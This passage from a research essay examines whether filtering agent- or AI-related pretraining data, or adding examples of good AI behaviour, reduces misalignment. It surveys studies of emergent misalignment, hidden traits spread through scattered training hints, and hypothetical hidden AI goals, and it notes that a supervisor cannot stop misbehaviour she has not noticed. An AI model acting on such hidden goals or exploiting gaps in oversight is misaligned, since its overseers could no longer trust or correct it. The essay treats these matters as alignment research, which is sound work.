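Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, even on the held-out questions. Once the good examples were added, filtering made little further difference. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered data contained no text about an AI in a high-stakes situation, whereas the good examples often showed an AI considering the wrong choice and explaining why it rejected it.

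Further training narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered networks from 14 points to 6 on the article questions, and from 18 to 8 on the held-out ones. Depending on the prompt, the remaining gap on the article questions ranged from 4 to 10 points. Training each network took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so Tice and colleagues trained only one of each kind and can't say how much the scores would vary between runs. The advantage of the good examples is far too large for this to be a concern, but the remaining advantage of filtering is less certain.

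Surprisingly, in the last row of the table, the network trained on extra documents about bad AI systems behaved better after further training than the one trained without them. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But timing mattered. When they added the bad examples only in the final stage, the network chose the misaligned answer to 67% of the article questions before further training and 42% afterwards.

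Good examples also worked when added late. Either way, they slightly lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability, by two to four percentage points.

### What two-choice questions leave open

A network that guesses on every question chooses the misaligned answer half the time, so the unfiltered network's 45% may not mean that it had learned to scheme. It would score about the same if it guessed on three-quarters of the questions and answered the rest like the filtered network:

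(0.75 × 50) + (0.25 × 31) ≈ 45

Guessing can't explain all the results, because the network given bad examples late in training scored well above 50%. Text about AI can therefore push a network towards misaligned answers, but ordinary web text may have a weaker effect than the gap between 45% and 31% suggests. On a separate personality test, the filtered network scored worse than the unfiltered one on traits such as manipulativeness. Tice and colleagues think its answers on that test were closer to guesses because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

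The questions are a reasonable test of whether a model favours aligned answers. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer on fewer than 1% of them when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and on 99% when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. But a model may know which answer is good without acting on it. Tice and colleagues used two-choice questions because their networks were too weak to carry out long tasks, where misbehaviour would matter more.

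The good examples may also have worked partly because they resembled the test. The held-out questions came from a different source, but the same language model wrote both the questions and the examples, and both covered the same kinds of dilemma. When Tice and colleagues instead added fiction with kind and loyal AI characters, misaligned choices fell much less. They point out that most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, so the two sets of documents differed in more than their resemblance to the questions.

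Neither filtering nor good examples protected a network from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a network behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues trained their networks on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and all of them then gave extreme answers to unrelated questions. One that had been trained on the good examples recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

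Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar weakness using a task in which a network assigns ships to trade routes. They trained the network first on documents about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 worked examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the network followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of the worked examples favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. Both versions of the network endorsed the charter about equally when asked about it in conversation, so questions about its principles would not have revealed the difference.

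*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) filtered the data used to adapt finished models to new tasks, and also found a clearer benefit on multiple-choice tests than on open-ended ones. On multiple-choice questions, filtering reduced the misalignment from this adaptation by 26% in one model and 59% in another. In a broader audit of a third model's behavior, filtering also seemed to help, but the difference was within the margin of error.

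### Filters for agents as such

None of these studies built or tested a filter for agents in general. The closest is the word list of Tice and colleagues, which has 128 terms for intelligent entities. Their filter removed a document that mentioned a robot only if it also contained a negative word or a term that was enough on its own to remove it. The list did not target people or animals, so a murder mystery full of scheming people, a report of a football match or a description of a cat stalking a bird would have stayed in the data.

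None of these studies looked for agent representations in a filtered network. Tice and colleagues measured which answers their networks chose, and a network can choose fewer misaligned answers without any change in how it represents agents. Rathi and Radford came closest to testing representation with their probe for medical tokens, which showed that the filtered network still represented the medical category.

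## Whether filtering could keep a network from representing agents

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant call for more work on advanced AI that doesn't model human preferences, thinking or behaviour.

Their main reason is that such models make a system's work harder to check. Suppose a city uses an AI system to design its bus and train network. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to the city's engineers probably is good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may produce a design that wins the engineers' approval without being good.

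Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that if a programmer gets a plus or minus sign wrong, the system may pursue the opposite of its objective, which is worse if the objective concerns human welfare than if it concerns puzzles. A system that understands human psychology is better able to manipulate people, and if a system cares about human values, outsiders can threaten what it cares about. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer. A system that models people might also develop parts with their own goals, though Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people adds only slightly to this risk.

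STEM AI, a proposal from 2020, applies the idea to training data. A developer would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect the network to make sure it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Such a system should be worse at tricking people. If modelling agents encourages a system to become one, it might also be less likely to become an agent. But it couldn't help researchers align other AI systems with human values, so it might speed up dangerous technology without making it safer.

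Both proposals aim to keep out people, but a network might also learn about agents from foxes, chess programs or markets. The argument that topic filters can't be relied on to prevent this has five premises:

1. Filters select data by its content, such as its topic.
2. The cues to agency are relations between events, not content.
3. These relations remain in data with no human content.
4. They are enough for a network to form an agent representation.
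5. An agent representation brings back the risk that the filter should remove.

### Whether a filter could catch the cues

Current filters mostly select by content, since they are word lists and topic classifiers, but future ones might not. Clarke (2024), in *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, proposes having a language model score each piece of training data for any behaviour a developer wants to avoid, such as deception, and then remove or rewrite the worst pieces. Clarke estimates that this would cost about 4.3% as much as training a model like GPT-3, but did not test it by training a network. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) suggests that networks trained only to predict text could be better detectors than classifiers that follow written instructions. But a filter that judges one item at a time would still struggle with evidence spread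 over many items, such as a series of GPS positions that together show a deer heading for a pond.

Filtering out content usually removes relations too. If a filter removes every document that mentions a fox, it also removes the descriptions of what the fox did. This works for most text and for pictures with recognisable animals, but not for recordings that have neither words nor pictures. Rewriting documents instead of removing them can fail even for text. A language model could change "the fox stalked the rabbit" to "the fox froze whenever the rabbit looked up", which no longer mentions a goal but describes the contingency more clearly.

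Developers could instead discard whole data sets by source, as Maiwald and colleagues did with viral proteins. That would remove all chess games and animal tracks without having to detect agents in them. But goal-seekers also leave traces in data about other things. Weather radar picks up migrating birds, and seismometers pick up traffic. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about their designers. The relations are therefore likely to survive, but perhaps only in traces too faint to improve a network's predictions.

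### Harmless items that together convey a character

The best evidence that networks can learn from scattered hints comes from language models. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that these models can infer a fact that their training documents only imply. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a related experiment on models that had learned a pattern of choices, such as always taking the risky option. Some of these models could later describe themselves as risky.

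Hints can also convey a whole character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a blog post from the AI company Anthropic, cites an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to use archaic names for birds. The model could then answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states.

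Such data could get past a filter that checks each item separately. Suppose each old bird name is twice as likely to come from a 19th-century writer as from a modern one, and the names are independent evidence. A filter that removes only items with odds above 10 to 1 would keep every name, but ten names together favour the 19th century by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained a model on 4,000 stories in which one person helps another with a spreadsheet or an emotional problem. The helpers always give good advice, but their body language suggests that they dislike spreadsheets. A filter removed any story that either of two language models judged to state this preference explicitly. Despite the filter, the trained model was less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks.

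These results show that checking items one at a time can miss what they convey together. But all these models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so the results don't show that wordless data would teach a network what an agent is. The bird names only had to point to a kind of person the model had already learned to represent. A network trained on deer tracks would have no such representations and would have to learn what an agent is from the tracks alone. Kobayashi's networks did learn the goals of simple programs, but from recordings in which everything that moved had a goal.

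Learning from hints is also unreliable. *Connecting the Dots* reports that results varied a lot and depended on the wording of the prompt, and suggests that realistic training data would make the task harder because it contains so many irrelevant documents. It is therefore plausible but unproven that the cues in non-human data are enough for a network to represent agents.

### From agents in general to people

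A network that learned to represent agents would still need information about people to raise most of Kumar and Garrabrant's worries. For example, it couldn't tailor a transport plan to please engineers if it had learned only that deer go to ponds. A commenter on the Anthropic post makes a similar point by imagining a language model trained on the writing of Klingons, the aliens from *Star Trek*. The model could learn chemistry, which is the same everywhere, but it couldn't predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma.

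Some lessons about agents carry over to people. A network that predicts the tracks of wolves and deer might learn that a deer doesn't run from a wolf it hasn't noticed. The same lesson applies to a human supervisor, who doesn't stop misbehaviour she hasn't noticed.

A general idea of an agent could also help a network learn about people later, much as labels for animate and inanimate actors helped Treger and Ullman's network predict a new actor from a single example. O'Brien's filtered networks could make good use of facts in a prompt, so a network that already represented agents might need only a short conversation to start representing the user as an agent. It would still need to learn much more to manipulate the user skilfully, so filtering out human content could reduce the risk of manipulation even if the network represented agents.

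### From representing agents to acting like one

Another worry is that a network that represents agents will start to behave like an agent. The persona selection model describes in detail how this could happen in language models. A persona is a character that a network can imitate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring these can make the speaker's text easier to predict. A network that learns to predict human writing should therefore learn to imitate many kinds of people.

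Marks and colleagues propose that later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers users' questions. Each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like, so Bayes' rule applies:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character)

The last term depends on the original training data. This would explain emergent misalignment. If a model learns to insert security holes into users' code, malicious characters fit the examples better than helpful ones, so the model becomes more malicious in general. It would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies" in an answer about why humans crave sugar.

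If this account is right, removing agents from the training data would remove the characters that the Assistant comes from. But Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the network would be like an operating system that runs the characters, and only the characters would have goals. At the other, it would be a "shoggoth", an alien creature that merely plays the Assistant and has its own goals. In between, a simple mechanism might choose which character the network plays, and its choices could serve a goal that none of the characters has, such as keeping users engaged.

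One experiment complicates the simplest version of the operating-system view. The network had to finish a user's message about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the Assistant would get a harmless dice problem, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would have to write code for poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words. Across 50 versions of the test, the same network before its training as an assistant typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The Assistant's preferences had evidently spread beyond the Assistant's own lines, but this could happen whether or not there is a "shoggoth", a separate agent behind the Assistant.

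Filtering agents out of the training data may not prevent goal-directed behaviour, because the characters in that data are not always its only source. Marks and colleagues point out that networks can start from random numbers and reach superhuman strength at chess and Go without any examples of human play. These networks become goal-directed because training rewards them for winning. A developer who filtered out every agent and then used rewards to train the network to carry out tasks could still end up with an agent.

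An agent that grew out of a network with no knowledge of people might also be harder to understand. Marks and colleagues expect an assistant based on human characters to misbehave for familiar reasons, such as ambition or resentment, which researchers know how to look for, but this agent might not have such recognisable traits. This would be a serious drawback of training without human data if developers later made the system an agent, but a smaller one if they used it only for scientific predictions.

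Critics doubt the evidence for the persona selection model. One commented on the post that the opposite results would have fitted it equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, the critic argued, so if training on such code had not made models malicious, the persona selection model would have seemed to predict that too. The reply was that the code in the experiment looked deliberately bad, and that what matters is whether training makes malicious behaviour more common. The second point is convincing, and the critic conceded that the bird names are harder to explain away.

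*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account as roughly true of current models. It argues that personas will offer little protection once AI becomes superintelligent, because the training data contain no superintelligent characters to imitate and because rewards will shape the system differently from how people develop their values. A commenter replies that the traits developers have strengthened will probably persist as the system becomes more capable. If the critics are right that rewards matter more than characters, removing characters from the data will achieve even less.

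### Alternatives to filtering by topic

Three imaginary data sets help to compare the alternatives. The first contains simulations of orbits, collisions and light, the second lists of chess moves, and the third GPS tracks of deer and wolves. A topic filter for text about people or AI systems would remove nothing from any of them, because they contain no text. Other methods would have more effect:

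| Method | Physics only | Chess only | Animal tracks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove data with cues to agency | A crude detector removes light bending into water; a good one removes nothing | Every game goes | Little remains except tracks from collars that have fallen off |
| Shuffle the order of events | The laws of motion disappear | A list of common moves remains | A map of favourite places remains |
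| Remove only models of people | Almost nothing to remove | Games between programs replace games between people | Signs of roads, fences and hunters go |
| Add good examples | Nothing in the data can behave well or badly | It is unclear what a good example would be | A sheepdog stops on command, but the track doesn't include the command |
| Edit the network after training | Probably no agent representation to find | Predictions get worse if the network relies on the players' goals | Predictions get worse if the network relies on the animals' goals |

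Removing data by its cues requires a detector that can tell a deer from a beam of light, so the detector has to take into account how things respond when circumstances change. Even a good detector might leave too many recordings of goal-seekers. Suppose 500,000 of a million recordings contain a goal-seeker, and the detector removes 95% of these and mistakenly removes 5% of the others. Then 500,000 recordings remain, and 25,000 of them (5%) still contain a goal-seeker.

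In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, a smaller share than that was enough to change a model's behaviour. Researchers trained the model on 6,000 stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them (1.7%), the adviser responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without the 100 stories, the figure for rude users was 0.9%. But this model had already learned about insults and revenge from human writing, so a network trained from scratch might need many more examples.

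Filtering a broader collection of data by cue would mean discarding games, much of biology and market records. It could also remove useful abilities. Clarke notes that a model trained without deceptive language might be worse at detecting deception. Similarly, a network that had never encountered agents might make poor predictions about fish stocks or epidemics.

Shuffling the order of events removes contingency, but also nearly everything else worth learning. A more selective method would keep each animal's track in order but pair a deer's track from one day with a wolf's from another. The wolf's movements would then help predict the deer's only through shared habits, such as resting at noon. The deer would still take a short route round the fence, so efficiency and path variation would remain. With colliding balls, this method could even add the appearance of self-propulsion, because a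 ball that had bounced off another would now change direction with nothing near it.

Filtering only to keep a network from modeling people is closest to what Kumar and Garrabrant proposed, and it keeps far more of the data. For example, the network could still train on chess games between programs, which contain goals but not the typical mistakes of human beginners. This method makes sense if the main worry is manipulation, but it doesn't stop a network from representing agents or becoming one. The main drawback is that the network would be less useful, because many tasks are hard to specify without referring to what people want. Developers could also accidentally undo the filtering by asking people to rate the network's reasoning, since the ratings would give it new information about people.

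Adding examples of good behavior aims to influence what a network does with its agent representations, not to prevent them. This worked better than filtering in Tice and colleagues' experiments, but the examples probably have to resemble the system they are supposed to influence, so examples of a well-behaved sheepdog may have little effect on an AI assistant. *Story Imprinting* found that the Assistant picks up more habits from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, and more from people at Yale or Cambridge than from people at less prestigious universities.

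Good examples can also bring bad associations. Marks and colleagues mention a model that had learned to respond like the good Terminator in the second Terminator film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model behaved like the evil Terminator from that film.

Developers could instead leave the data intact and edit the network after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a network's internal state that correspond to personality traits form early in training and can still steer the finished assistant. Developers might therefore be able to identify an unwanted trait early and suppress it later. But the result suggests that training a network as an assistant weakens such traits without removing them, so anyone with access to the network's weights might be able to strengthen them again.

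An agent representation would be harder to remove without side effects, because a network that uses it to predict would predict less accurately without it, as the taxi network did without its goal compass. Developers would also have to find a general agent representation before editing it, and no known study has found one in a network trained only on non-human data.
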